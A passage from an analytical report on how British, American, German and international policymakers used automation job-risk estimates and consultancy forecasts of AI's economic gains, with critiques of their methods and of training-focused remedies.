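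Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked both witnesses their most awkward question. If technology was doing so much of the work, why was it not showing up in the national productivity figures? On the evidence he had heard, he said, Britain should be "massively more productive than we are now". Knowles-Cutler suggested that firms were not adopting the machines while labour was cheap and plentiful. Stringer pressed the point. After a break for a vote, Knowles-Cutler added that productivity had risen in the sectors that had adopted technology, such as car-making and retail, but hardly at all in business and financial services. That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that a technical estimate is of little use for predicting what will happen while workers remain cheap.

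### What the MPs did with 35 per cent and 15 million

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016. The report gave the two best-known British figures one after the other: 35 per cent of jobs at high risk in the next 10 to 20 years, and the Bank of England's figure of up to 15 million jobs "over the same time period". Haldane had given the Bank's figure only for the next few decades. The 15 million was also nearly half of all British jobs, but the MPs did not point out that this disagreed with the 35 per cent figure.

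However, the committee quoted Knowles-Cutler's caveats at length directly after the figures, which few newspapers had done. It also included the views of witnesses who expected new jobs to replace the old, and of others who thought AI would mostly help people do their existing work.

The committee was less careful with other consultancy and bank numbers. It repeated McKinsey's statement that society was changing ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and at 300 times the scale, "or roughly 3,000 times the impact". The 3,000 is 10 multiplied by 300, and the committee did not explain what the scale measured. It also repeated a Barclays estimate that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to manufacturing output over a decade, or nearly £49 for every pound invested. The chapter on jobs did not include Stringer's question about productivity.

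The recommendations on work concerned education, training and the government's Digital Strategy, which had been due in January 2016 and was already late when the inquiry began. The committee wrote that nobody could yet foresee exactly how work would change, and that people would need to keep learning new skills throughout their lives. It had called for action on digital skills in three earlier reports, and the job figures made that request sound more pressing. The government published the strategy in March 2017.

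The MPs also found that the government had largely ignored a 2014 study of the future of work by the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body. The study set out several scenarios for a more automated economy and steps that ministers and employers could take. The government's evidence did not mention it. In July 2016, while the inquiry was under way, ministers announced that the Commission would close.

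MPs could check the figures through a later briefing on AI from the House of Commons Library, which does research for members. It linked to the Deloitte, Bank of England, PwC and OECD estimates, and to Full Fact's article explaining how some of them differed.

### The Taylor Review, the Good Work Plan and the Lords

In July 2017 Matthew Taylor published *Good Work*, a review of employment practices for the prime minister, Theresa May. It lists automation last among five challenges for the labour market, after weak wage growth, poor productivity, a shortage of graduate-level jobs, and new business models such as app-based work. Taylor's team wrote that discussions of automation were "often controversial, with widely varying predictions" of job losses, and that past technology had created jobs as well as replacing labour. The RSA, the charity that Taylor ran, took a similar line in its own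 work, quoting Oxford's 35 per cent estimate for the UK and describing forecasts as ranging "from the catastrophic to the subdued".

The government responded with the Good Work Plan on 17 December 2018, according to *Taylor Review* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its main measures dealt with rights at work, such as giving every worker a written statement of terms from the first day and calculating holiday pay over 52 weeks instead of 12. The case for or against these changes did not depend on how many jobs machines could do.

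The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence spent ten months studying AI and published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. The committee expected significant disruption to the labour market but considered forecasts of the jobs AI would destroy or create inevitably speculative. Much of its concern over skills was about a shortage of workers, and nearly all the companies that gave evidence said that people with advanced training in machine learning were hard to find and expensive to hire.

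Coverage of the Lords committee's report varied. FE News' *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* reported the recommendation that schools and colleges should prepare people to work alongside AI. The technology site Verdict wrote that workers "must be prepared for a jobless future" and that up to 50 per cent of jobs were set to be lost. A later Lords inquiry into large language models, which finished in early 2024, found no plausible evidence that AI was about to cause widespread unemployment, according to Building's *Lords report downplays new tech's potential to disrupt labour market*.

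### Oxford's account of its own influence

The University of Oxford listed most of these documents, often with page references, in the case study it submitted to the 2021 assessment of university research. Public funding bodies use the assessment to help decide how to share out research money, so Oxford had good reason to make the strongest case it could. The table compares Oxford's claims about American and British policy with what the documents contain.

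| Oxford's claim | What the record shows | How officials used the figures |
|---|---|---|
| The research influenced "the 2014 Acts" on young people's skills | The Council named one 2014 act, which became law 19 months before its analysis | Calculated with them |
| The White House built on the work to propose three strategies | The team thought most of the strategies important whatever happened with automation | Cited them and reused the wage calculation |
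| The Taylor Review used the paper's methodology | Taylor's team introduced the subject by noting how widely predictions varied | Cited them |
| The review shaped "Britain's industrial plan", the Good Work Plan | The plan was mainly about employment rights | No clear use |
| Osborne's research helped the Commons committee reach its recommendations | The call for action on digital skills repeated earlier reports | Cited them and questioned Osborne |

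The claim about 2014 is the weakest. The Oxford paper appeared ten months before the act became law, so members of Congress could have read it in time. But Oxford's evidence is two pages of the 2016 Economic Report, where the Council listed the act as something the administration had already done and did not suggest that the paper had influenced it.

Oxford credited Osborne's research with assisting three of the Commons committee's recommendations: the Digital Strategy, a standing commission on AI, and a leadership council for robotics. But the government had already promised the leadership council in March 2015, a year before the inquiry opened. The commission was to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, and the percentage of jobs at risk was at most one consideration. Osborne's evidence to the inquiry covered more than jobs, and the MPs quoted the part on whether engineers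 can check that AI systems work as intended.

Oxford's evidence is weaker for two other British reviews. It said that Charles Bean's review of economic statistics and a paper on AI by Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, cited Osborne and Frey after Osborne advised officials. But for Bean's review, it pointed to an annex on the people and organisations consulted. Oxford also wrote that McKinsey had used the research in its work on automation, though McKinsey's estimate did not depend on the Oxford labels.

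The Oxford Martin School (2016) announced that the Council of Economic Advisers had used its research in that year's Economic Report. This claim was well supported, since anyone can follow the calculation from the scores to the three medians, and such use is more than most academic papers achieve. But Oxford offered no evidence that the figures changed a decision, such as a minute or budget paper in which officials gave the estimate as their reason, or a policy that changed after they had seen it. The absence of a document does not prove that no decision changed, because this kind of influence often leaves no trace, and a minister may remember the 47 per cent figure long after forgetting where it came from.

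### The business department commissions an estimate

The business department gave a clearer sign of influence in Britain, too late for Oxford's list, when it commissioned PwC to estimate how AI, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles would affect jobs and the demand for skills. PwC's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* follows Frey and Osborne's pattern. In July 2019 a workshop of experts judged how far machines could automate a broad range of occupations. PwC trained a model on their answers and applied it to the OECD's survey of adult skills.

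PwC's experts gave separate answers for 5, 10 and 20 years, which corrected one fault of the 2013 exercise, whose question had no date attached. PwC kept the 70 per cent threshold. Lewis Silkin's *The potential impact of artificial intelligence on UK employment* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports PwC's estimate that about 7 per cent of existing jobs could face a high probability of automation within five years. PwC also expected AI to create many jobs, mostly in services that are hard to automate, such as health and personal care. Officials had now paid for a new estimate instead of only quoting an existing one, so the Oxford study had at least affected what the government chose to measure.

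The British government told the House of Lords in April 2026 that its AI and the Future of Work Unit had published a first assessment in January (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Hiring had been falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but the unit stressed that it was unclear whether AI was the cause.

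## How did other governments and international bodies use the figures?

Researchers estimated the share of jobs at risk of automation in other countries by applying Frey and Osborne's American scores to local jobs. Coelli and Borland list studies that did this for Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries. The World Trade Organization's 2017 report added Canada and New Zealand, according to the University of Oxford. The method did not require researchers to assess what machines could do in local workplaces.

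### Matching one country's jobs to another's scores

Germany's labour ministry commissioned one of the clearest accounts of the procedure from the ZEW institute in Mannheim. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* ("Applying the Frey/Osborne study to Germany"), started with Frey and Osborne's automation score for each American occupation. They used one official table to convert American job codes into international ones and another to convert those into German codes, then counted the Germans in each job.

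German and American occupation codes do not match one to one. Suppose a German category has 100,000 office workers and corresponds to four American occupations, scored 0.98, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. The median score is 0.65, just below the high-risk threshold of 0.7, so an analyst who uses the median counts none of the workers as high-risk, while one who spreads them evenly over the four occupations counts 50,000. Bonin and colleagues spread workers evenly, because medians pull scores towards the middle and even spreading had distorted the results less in a test on American data. But this assumes the four occupations are equally common in Germany, and one of them may employ nearly everyone in the category.

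The procedure also assumes that people with the same job title do the same work in Germany and the United States. Bonin and colleagues checked this against the OECD's survey of adult skills and found that the amount of analytical and interactive work in the same broad occupational group differed between the two countries.

Bonin and colleagues first estimated that 42 per cent of German workers were in high-risk occupations. The same calculation gave 49 per cent for the United States, slightly above Frey and Osborne's 47 because the employment data differed. Germany has more clerks and craft workers and fewer managers and professionals, which had suggested that its figure would be higher than the American one. The researchers warned that the even spreading might have blurred the result.

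ING-DiBa's *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming"), by Brzeski and Burk, estimated that technology threatened 18.3 million of 30.9 million jobs in Germany in their present form, or 59 per cent. On a total of 30.9 million, the gap between 42 and 59 per cent is more than 5 million jobs. Both teams took their job counts from the Federal Employment Agency, which suggests that the matching was the main cause of the gap.

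### From 42 to 12 per cent

The ZEW team gave the ministry a second figure in the same report, dated 14 April 2015. It came from the task-based method that two of the three researchers used again a year later in the OECD study.

| Calculation | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ING-DiBa, by occupation | 59% | not estimated |
| ZEW, by occupation | 42% | 49% |
| ZEW, by workers' tasks | 12% | 9% |

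Changing the method also reversed the order of the two countries. Bonin and colleagues suggested that Americans more often teach, give presentations, plan other people's work and read manuals, all of which were associated with lower scores.

The correction from 42 to 12 percent is less reliable than it appears. The method works well only if high-scoring and low-scoring jobs involve clearly different tasks. Bonin and colleagues reported that the tasks were too similar and that the data showed no clear link between tasks and scores. They treated this as a central finding, concluding that people in supposedly risky occupations also do work that is hard to automate.

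The survey's questions may have been too broad to tell the jobs apart. If so, the model would have pulled most scores towards the middle, whatever people did at work. The 12 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that the 42 per cent estimate was fragile than that 12 per cent was right.

Bonin and colleagues told the ministry not to read either number as a forecast of job losses. They thought Frey and Osborne had encouraged that reading by writing of jobs "at risk" when the two had estimated only what was technically possible. They used self-driving cars to show how adoption could lag behind what was technically possible. Drivers might not want to give up control, the law on accidents was unsettled, and the Boston Consulting Group expected automated vehicles to reach only 10 per cent of the total by 2035.

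They recommended training, especially for people with little schooling. The average automation probability in Germany was 80 per cent for workers with only primary education and 18 per cent for those with a doctorate. They also asked for better data from companies on the technology in use and what happened to jobs and wages afterwards, which occupation scores could not provide.

### Work 4.0

The ministry published a Green Paper, a consultation document, in the same month as the ZEW report, according to Eurofound's *Germany*. It called the project "Work 4.0", after "Industry 4.0", the German name for the digitalisation of manufacturing. One question it asked, according to its *White Paper Work 4.0*, was whether machines were taking work away or preparing the way for new jobs. Over the next 18 months the ministry consulted unions, employers, researchers and the public, partly through a film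 festival.

The White Paper came out in November 2016 under Andrea Nahles, a Social Democrat. It cited both Frey and Osborne and the ZEW study, according to the University of Oxford. In an LSE blog post, *How to shape the future of work*, Silke Breimaier of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation writes that the White Paper's main assumption is a massive change in occupations without mass job losses. That is close to what Bonin and colleagues had advised.

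The White Paper's main proposals were:

- turning unemployment insurance into "employment insurance", with an individual right to careers guidance and further training
- giving workers more choice over when and where they work, subject to agreements between unions and employers
- opening a personal account for everyone at the start of working life, with some initial capital, to pay for training or career breaks
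- bringing self-employed people into the state pension scheme.

The ZEW report is most relevant to the training proposal, since Bonin and colleagues had recommended more training. The case for flexible hours or for pensions for the self-employed would have been the same whether the estimate was 12 or 42 per cent. The ministry gained a response to the 47 per cent figure from a study it had commissioned itself. The White House had no equivalent study when it printed "9 to 47 percent" the following month.

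German readers had other figures to choose from. Böckler Impuls (2015), a digest from a union-linked foundation, reported an estimate that industry could lose 490,000 jobs by 2025 and gain 430,000. The net loss of 60,000 measures something different from the far more alarming-sounding figure of 18.3 million threatened jobs.

The uncorrected 42 per cent figure remained in use. interface's *The Future of Work*, a paper on German and American policy, described 42 per cent of German employment and 47 per cent of American jobs as "threatened by 'computerization'". Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies* blamed transferred estimates of this kind for "widespread automation angst". ZEW also simplified its own results. Its *The Digital Transformation of the Labour Market* said that 9 per cent of jobs in OECD countries would become technically automatable "in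 the next two decades", a time frame that its researchers had not given.

### Two-thirds of jobs in the developing world

The highest figures were for poorer countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation "from a technological standpoint". The Bank said the share was higher than in richer economies because many of these jobs had already disappeared there.

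The calculation again used Frey and Osborne's scores, with household surveys and labour statistics from dozens of countries. According to a note under the chart, the World Bank's team weighted each occupation's probability by employment. The two-thirds therefore appears to be an average probability, like the Bank of England's estimate of 15 million British jobs, and is not comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, which is the share of jobs scoring above 0.7. Haldane's similar calculation for the United States gave up to 80 million jobs, well over half of American employment, so some of the apparent gap between rich and poor countries comes from the change of measure.

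The figures for China (77 per cent) and India (69 per cent) come from the same chart. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, quoted both in a speech in October 2016, along with 85 per cent for Ethiopia. All three are unadjusted. The chart also shows lower figures that allow for slower adoption, based on how long earlier technologies took to reach each country.

Even the World Bank's lower estimates account only for delays in adopting technology, not for low wages. The Bank said low wages would also slow automation, because a machine saves an employer less when labour is cheap. Only about a third of urban jobs in a sample of developing countries used any digital technology.

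The matching problem is also much worse here than in Germany. The Bank gave a probability of computerisation for subsistence farmers, an occupation that Frey and Osborne's American list does not include. The nearest entries are farm labourers, scored 0.87, and farmers and farm managers, scored about 0.05. Neither score is much use to a finance minister considering families who grow their own food with hand tools. In a country where much of the population farms, choosing one entry over the other could move the national figure by tens of percentage points.

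The Bank's economists used the figure to argue for better education and training and for rethinking social protection. They reasoned that school reforms take many years to work, and that slow adoption of automation gave governments time to make them. They did not expect mass unemployment, and described Keynes's fear of it as a fallacy.

Others repeated at least some of the caveats along with the number. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017), a chart for a report on Africa, mentioned low wages and slow adoption immediately after the two-thirds figure. But it applied the figure to jobs "both in Africa and elsewhere", which would include rich countries, for which the Bank had given lower estimates. Edwards (2016) reports in *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift?* that experts at the Bank's 2016 annual meetings discussed how to keep workers from being left out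 of the digital revolution.

### Acceptance and doubt elsewhere

Some bodies used the transferred figure largely unchanged. For the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, Chang and Huynh matched the Oxford scores to labour force surveys in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Lippolis reports that they put 56 per cent of employment in the five countries at high risk over the next couple of decades. Their estimate assumes that the same American job descriptions fit work in all five countries, from Bangkok's offices to Cambodia's farms. In Australia, Hugh Durrant-Whyte and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 40 per cent of jobs were threatened. Coelli and Borland published a detailed criticism of the underlying scores four years later.

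France and New Zealand were more sceptical. In his 2018 report on AI strategy for the French government, the mathematician and MP Cédric Villani called the effect on the number of jobs highly uncertain and proposed a public laboratory to study how work was changing. New Zealand's Productivity Commission concluded in 2020 that the country's problem was too little new technology, not too much. That conclusion makes sense if slow productivity growth matters more than the number of jobs at risk.

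### One technology, eight national debates

If the figures had shaped public debate directly, countries with similar figures should have had similar debates. Britain and Sweden are a useful test, because Jeremy Bowles's estimates for Bruegel put about 47 per cent of jobs in each country at high risk of automation.

Marenco and Seidl (2021), in *The discursive construction of digitalization*, compared debates about digital work in Sweden, Germany, the UK, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. They collected 6,235 newspaper articles from 2013 to 2019 and 2,337 policy documents by governments, unions and employers. (Some of the 2,337 are chapters, because they split long documents.) They translated everything into English by machine and analysed it in three ways:

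- They counted positive and negative words, using a dictionary designed for political texts, and checked the results with four others.
- They extracted the key words and phrases from each country's texts.
- They used a statistical model to sort the texts into 60 topics and estimated how common each topic was in each country.

They also interviewed officials, union representatives and experts in France, Spain, Italy and Germany.

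Sweden had by far the most positive debate. British and Irish newspapers were much more negative than their countries' policy documents, and articles about automation destroying jobs or widening inequality were most prominent there. German and Swedish policy documents gave more attention to skills and education.

Marenco and Seidl attribute these differences mainly to institutions. Swedish employers and unions jointly run councils that support and retrain people who lose their jobs, so workers have less to fear from new machines. Ylva Johansson, then Sweden's employment minister, said, "The jobs disappear, and then we train people for new jobs." British unions had no part in drafting the government's digital industrial strategy, so they took their complaints to the public, often in dramatic terms. Poland had little tradition of negotiation between unions, employers and government, and its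 policy documents were unusually gloomy.

They derive four types of debate from this. Where governments, unions and employers work together, they tend to prepare for a technology they see as an opportunity, and to compensate the losers from one they see as a threat. Where they are in conflict, each side promotes its own version of the opportunity, or people try to stop a technology they see as a threat. In Poland, for example, taxi drivers' dispute with Uber led to attacks on its cars.

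The comparison between Sweden and Britain fits this explanation, but eight countries are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of other national differences. Marenco and Seidl did argue that economic structure was not the cause, by comparing Sweden with Britain and Ireland, which also have large service sectors and many digitally advanced firms. A larger problem for judging the Oxford figures is that the texts cover app-based work as well as automation. An angry article about Uber drivers' pay makes a country's debate more negative even if the journalist had never heard of the 47 per cent estimate.

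Marenco and Seidl describe the German labour ministry's Work 4.0 White Paper as a focal point that moved the debate towards training, working time and data protection, on which unions and employers could find some common ground. German unions had often been defensive about new technology, but they began negotiating over how companies would use it, mostly through works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in firms.

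## Which policies did the figures support?

German unions and employers could agree on training, and it was the usual remedy elsewhere too. In *Constructing the 'Future of Work'*, Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack (2021) examined 195 English-language documents published by government agencies, international organisations, think tanks and consultancies between 2013 and 2018, almost exactly the years of the best-known job estimates. They used qualitative coding, reading each text and tagging its passages by the problem described, the way it was framed and the policy recommended.

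In the dominant account, new technology was a major cause of problems in the labour market, and individuals had the main responsibility for coping by "upskilling", or learning skills that employers would still pay for. Schlögl and his colleagues found that this account varied between types of institution.

This is the best systematic evidence of what the literature recommended. It can't show that a percentage led anyone to recommend training, or that a government then paid for it. The sample is in English, so it leaves out debates held mainly in other languages.

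### Why training?

Exposure estimates are easily used to argue for training. Most studies found that workers with little schooling tended to hold the more exposed jobs, which made education look protective. But the scores apply to jobs, so a cashier who earns a diploma is safer only if there is a vacancy in a less exposed occupation. If everyone in a town earned a degree, its shops and offices would still offer the same jobs, at least at first.

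The White House conceded in December 2016 that most of its proposals would matter with or without AI, and its training calculations support this. The largest federal programme trained about 175,000 people a year. The White House suggested increasing the programme's funding sixfold, from $3 billion to $18 billion, to match Germany's spending as a share of GDP. At an assumed $6,000 per person, the extra $15 billion would retrain another 2.5 million people a year.

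The calculation used Germany as its benchmark and left out the estimate that "9 to 47 percent" of jobs were under threat. Including that range could have made a large difference. At a pace of about 2.5 million people a year, retraining the 65 million Americans in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations would take 26 years, while retraining 9 percent of the workforce, about 12 million people, would take five.

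The White House team also wanted the public to pay for training. Telling workers to keep their skills up to date is a different policy, though both appear in the literature as "training".

### The economic prize

In the same years, consultancies also forecast how much extra output AI would bring. Accenture (2016) said that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 per cent. In June 2017 PwC launched *Sizing the prize* at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, and put the gain to the world economy from AI in 2030 at up to 14 per cent of GDP, or $15.7 trillion.

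PwC explained its method in a technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). It estimated how much AI would raise output per worker, partly by replacing workers and partly by helping them. With the German research organisation Fraunhofer, it also rated nearly 300 uses of AI for how far they might improve products, tailor them to customers or save people time. It then fed both sets of results into a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations that links households, firms, governments and trade. In the model, world GDP reached about $114 trillion in 2030 without new AI, and the $15.7 trillion is the amount AI added to that.

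The inputs to PwC's model were weaker than the model itself. PwC had no data on how much AI firms used, so it used data on a broader category of equipment that included AI and assumed that AI would affect productivity in the same way as the rest. It used one country to represent each region, with Argentina for Latin America and Britain for Northern Europe. PwC attributed about 58 per cent of the projected gain in 2030 to better and more varied products, and acknowledged that it had little quantitative research to help it value quality.

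PwC took the number of workers whom machines would replace from its own job automation study, which was also the source of its estimate that 38 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. That study drew on the Oxford scores, so Frey and Osborne's 70 labels influenced the GDP forecast as well. The forecast gain in GDP grew with the number of jobs PwC judged that machines could take over. In North America, replacing workers accounted for 5.7 of the 14.5 percentage points of extra GDP.

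Accenture's forecast rested on a bolder idea. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^(1−α) × L^α

where K is capital, L is labour, α is labour's share of income, and A is total factor productivity, which covers everything that lets the same capital and labour produce more. If α is two-thirds, doubling K raises output by only about 26 per cent, because the new machines have no extra workers to run them. A new technology normally enters through A. Purdy and Daugherty (2016), in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, written for Accenture, treated AI as a new factor of production alongside capital and labour. If software can stand in for workers, firms can keep adding both, and growth can stay high for longer.

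All these forecasts depend on what happens to people who lose their jobs. The table follows PwC's comparison of its own study with its rivals'.

| Firm | Forecast | Horizon | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | US output 35% higher | 2035 | Total employment stays constant in the long run |
| McKinsey | 0.8% to 1.4% more growth a year | 50 years | They return to work, as productive as in 2014 |
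| PwC | World GDP up to 14% higher | 2030 | New jobs appear as spending rises |

McKinsey and Accenture assumed that lasting unemployment would not happen. That is a reasonable way to isolate a technology's effect on output, and the assumption may be right. But a minister who read a job estimate beside a GDP forecast could not tell that the forecast depended on displaced workers finding new jobs, which the job estimate had made people worry would not happen.

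PwC tested its result by changing some assumptions. If the world took ten more years to adopt AI, the gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion. With later but faster adoption it was $14.2 trillion, and with a smaller benefit from product quality it was $15.2 trillion. None of the three scenarios assumed that a given amount of AI would raise productivity by less, or included any cost from systems that went wrong, so they made the forecast look more reliable than it was. A Facebook-funded 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group had put the gain at an average of $149 billion to $295 billion a year over ten years, well under 1 per cent of world GDP.

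In *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, PwC also warned readers to take its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", "as opposed to direct estimates of future economic growth". The baseline already assumed that technology would keep improving at the usual rate. If AI turned out to be just the next source of that improvement, it could do everything PwC expected without raising GDP in 2030 above the baseline.

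*The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), which reported the launch on the World Economic Forum's own website, omits this caveat from its title. PwC's technical report is also inconsistent, giving the same result as "could be up to 14% higher" in one place and "will be 14% higher" in another.

### The forecasts in national strategies

Britain's best-known figure came from Accenture, which estimated that AI could add $814 billion to the UK's yearly output in 2035, raising it from $3,206 billion to $4,020 billion. According to Tech Monitor, this meant growth of 3.9 per cent a year instead of 2.5.

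In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published a review for the British government, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. Digital Watch's *Report outlines recommendations for UK to advance in AI* lists the same $814 billion, converted to £630 billion, and the same two growth rates. Tennant (2017), in *AI could add £630bn to UK economy, suggests new review*, credited the estimate to the review, although it came from a consultancy.

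PwC published a smaller estimate than Accenture's, putting the British gain at about 10 per cent of GDP by 2030. Information Age's *Artificial intelligence could add ‘£232BN to UK GDP by 2030’* gave this in pounds. Accenture's forecast was nearly £400 billion higher, only partly because it was for 2035.

Hall and Pesenti recommended easier access to data, more people with deep expertise in AI and more training in the skills needed to work with it. These were sensible proposals for building an AI industry, but the £630 billion measured what Britain might gain from using AI throughout its economy, and a country can use systems built by companies elsewhere. Frontier Economics, which worked with Accenture on the modelling, wrote in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* that the productivity gains would come "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly".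 The forecast therefore assumed wide adoption, and Hall and Pesenti used it to argue for faster adoption.

The recommendations would have been much the same with an estimate of £232 billion. The larger figure mainly helped make the case for giving AI money and attention ahead of other industries. In April 2018 the government announced an AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry worth nearly £1 billion, which adopted many of the review's proposals.

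In June 2018, India's planning body, NITI Aayog, published a national AI strategy that opened with Accenture's estimate that AI could add $957 billion to the Indian economy by 2035. Four months earlier, PwC had explained that it could not model AI adoption in India because it lacked data on automation, productivity and products. It had instead put India in a "rest of world" group that gained only through trade with countries that adopted AI.

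GDP forecasts also supported arguments for moving quickly better than job estimates did. In PwC's slow scenario, a ten-year delay cost $4.5 trillion. PwC expected almost 70 per cent of the gains to go to China and North America, which encouraged governments elsewhere to see AI as a race they were losing. The job estimates could support slowing down or spending on workers first, while the forecasts of extra output mostly supported investment in research, data and business adoption.

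### Did consultancies gain from the numbers?

Consultancies sell advice about automation, so large estimates could bring them business. In *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* (2019), Morgan, an economist at Leeds Beckett University, compares the reports to stock market analysts' research notes and calls one series a "signaling device to attract clients".

PwC wrote of its GDP results, "We are using these insights to help our clients". After its growth forecast, Accenture (2017) estimated that AI could raise companies' profitability by an average of 38 per cent by 2035. Deloitte turned its work on job risk into a workforce-planning product. The British government was also a customer. The business department's 2021 report on AI and jobs used PwC's research, and Computer Weekly's *AI estimated to provide 10% boost to UK GDP by 2030* reported the estimated economic gain alongside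 the warning about job losses. PwC later estimated the economic effects of AI and fourteen other emerging technologies for the UK government's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*.

A motive does not prove bias, though, and the figures only weakly support the accusation. If the wish for clients had pushed up the job estimates, consultancies should have produced the highest ones. The most famous high figure for the United States came from two academics. PwC's was lower, and McKinsey estimated that machines could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations. The Bank of England, which had no automation services to sell, put 35 per cent of British jobs at high risk, the same share as Deloitte. The lowest GDP forecast came from the study that a technology company had paid for.

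Academics and central bankers had their own reasons for publishing estimates. Morgan notes that British universities must demonstrate the "impact" of their research, and a much-quoted percentage does that very well. Central banks have to consider wages and productivity. The numbers are similar mainly because they draw on the same Oxford scores, which anyone could download.

The firms mainly replied that their forecasts were careful and that AI would also create jobs. PwC published its assumptions and sensitivity tests, and told Bloomberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Could Add 10% to U.K. GDP, PwC Says*, that products and services built on AI would create jobs to offset those lost. Publishing the assumptions answers part of the complaint, because outsiders can see where the forecast is weak, which they could not do with McKinsey's unpublished ratings. It does not explain why the reports so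 often ended with the kind of advice the firms sell.

Commercial interest probably influenced which remedies the reports included more than it influenced the size of their estimates. A consultancy can help a client adopt new technology or retrain staff, but it has much less to offer a client whose workers want a stronger union or a shorter week.

Morgan makes a related criticism of Britain's 2017 Made Smarter review, a government-commissioned study of digital technology in industry that sixteen senior executives helped to lead. The review forecast 295,000 jobs lost and 470,000 gained. It defended its findings as reasonable because the same research groups, including Boston Consulting, had reached equivalent results for other countries, and because participants in industry workshops had agreed. Morgan objects that the industry experts had read the same well-publicised reports as the consultants,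 so their agreement was not independent evidence.

### Wages, bargaining power and working time

Critics say this literature left out what decides whether workers gain or lose from a new machine. In 2017 the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with links to the unions, argued that policies weakening workers' bargaining power, not automation, had held down American wages. Morgan makes a similar point about British officials. In his 2015 speech, Haldane gave three possible responses to automation, "relax, retrain or redistribute". By 2018 Carney, his governor, was emphasising a newer estimate of about 10 per cent of jobs, less than a third of the figure in Haldane's speech, but he still proposed retraining, with new institutions to provide it throughout life.

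The job estimates made it easier to neglect job quality. Frey and Osborne left wages and regulation out of their calculation, and none of the exposure scores includes union membership or hours. If a warehouse employer introduces a device that times a worker's every movement, the job counts as safe because it survives, though it may have become much worse.

In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026), an economist at Leeds University, uses this sort of case to criticise upskilling, because training does not stop employers from using technology to take skill out of a job. He argues that the quality of work depends on pay and on how much freedom and creativity it allows, and that automation should also shorten the working week. He wants workers to have more say over technology, including through ownership of firms, but admits that the chances of such changes are slim. Even critics find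 the 47 per cent estimate hard to quote accurately, and Spencer repeats it as a statement about the next 20 years.

Brown and Verhulst, of the Bertelsmann Foundation and the GovLab research centre, wrote that people often "cherry picked" statistics to support a single policy for the future of work. They also cited Frey and Osborne as finding that 47 per cent of tasks could be automated by 2033, although that figure was the share of US jobs at high risk of automation.

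Most of the literature neglected institutions, but not every government did. In 2016 the White House team devoted several pages to them. It pointed out that inequality had risen more in the United States since the 1970s than in other rich countries that had seen similar technological change, and it named collective bargaining and minimum wages among the influences on pay. It also noted that fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance, and proposed extending the benefits.

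Germany went further on working time. Its ministry proposed a Working Time Choice Act and, according to the LSE blog post on Work 4.0, was already working on a legal right to return to full-time hours after working part-time. These proposals suggest a limit to the critics' case, because a government that cared about bargaining power or working time could act on them even if the estimates left them out. The estimates did give officials who preferred training a technical-sounding and uncontroversial reason for it.

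### Can a forecast help to bring about its own future?

The sociology of expectations studies how visions of the future affect the present, for example by attracting money or persuading firms to follow each other. Vicsek (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, applies the idea to forecasts about jobs. She argues that experts on both sides of the debate treated AI as something that acts on society by itself, hid the uncertainty, and set hope against fear. As a result, people discussed how to adapt to the technology more readily than which technology to build.

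Morgan suggests that if firms believe their rivals will automate, each has a reason to do it first, and governments have a reason to help. A similar process may operate in research. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI did so well in the media, and connects the popularity of such visions to how research is directed and innovation is funded.

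This is plausible, but Vicsek reviewed the literature and interpreted experts' positions. She did not measure the effects of any forecast. The closest thing to a test case is the British review, in which public money came after Accenture's figure, but the government had commissioned the review because it was already interested in AI. To separate the forecast's effect, a researcher would need something like two similar governments, only one of which had seen the figure, or firms that changed their investment plans soon after reading it.

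Sweden and Britain had almost the same estimates but very different debates, which suggests that the estimates alone did not determine the debates. A forecast of job losses can also look wrong because a government acted on it. If the government retrains people in time, few of them lose their jobs. A sceptic could read the same result as proof that nobody needed the warning.

The research project BEYOND4.0 (2019), which studies digital technology and work in the European Union, assumes that the effects of technology are "socially negotiated" between firms, governments and others. Consistent with this assumption, Vicsek recommends scenario building, in which people work through several possible futures, and backcasting, in which they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. A labour ministry could start from a 30-hour week, for instance, and ask what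 wages, machines and laws it would require. The ministry would still need some estimate of how much work machines could do, which Vicsek's method does not help to produce.

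## Did the figures draw attention away from reliability and control?

A ministry can't use an estimate of how much work machines could do to determine how often they would fail or who would answer for the failures. Showing that the estimates made governments neglect these questions is much harder than showing that the estimates left them out, since officials can consider both job figures and AI safety.

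### How often does the machine fail?

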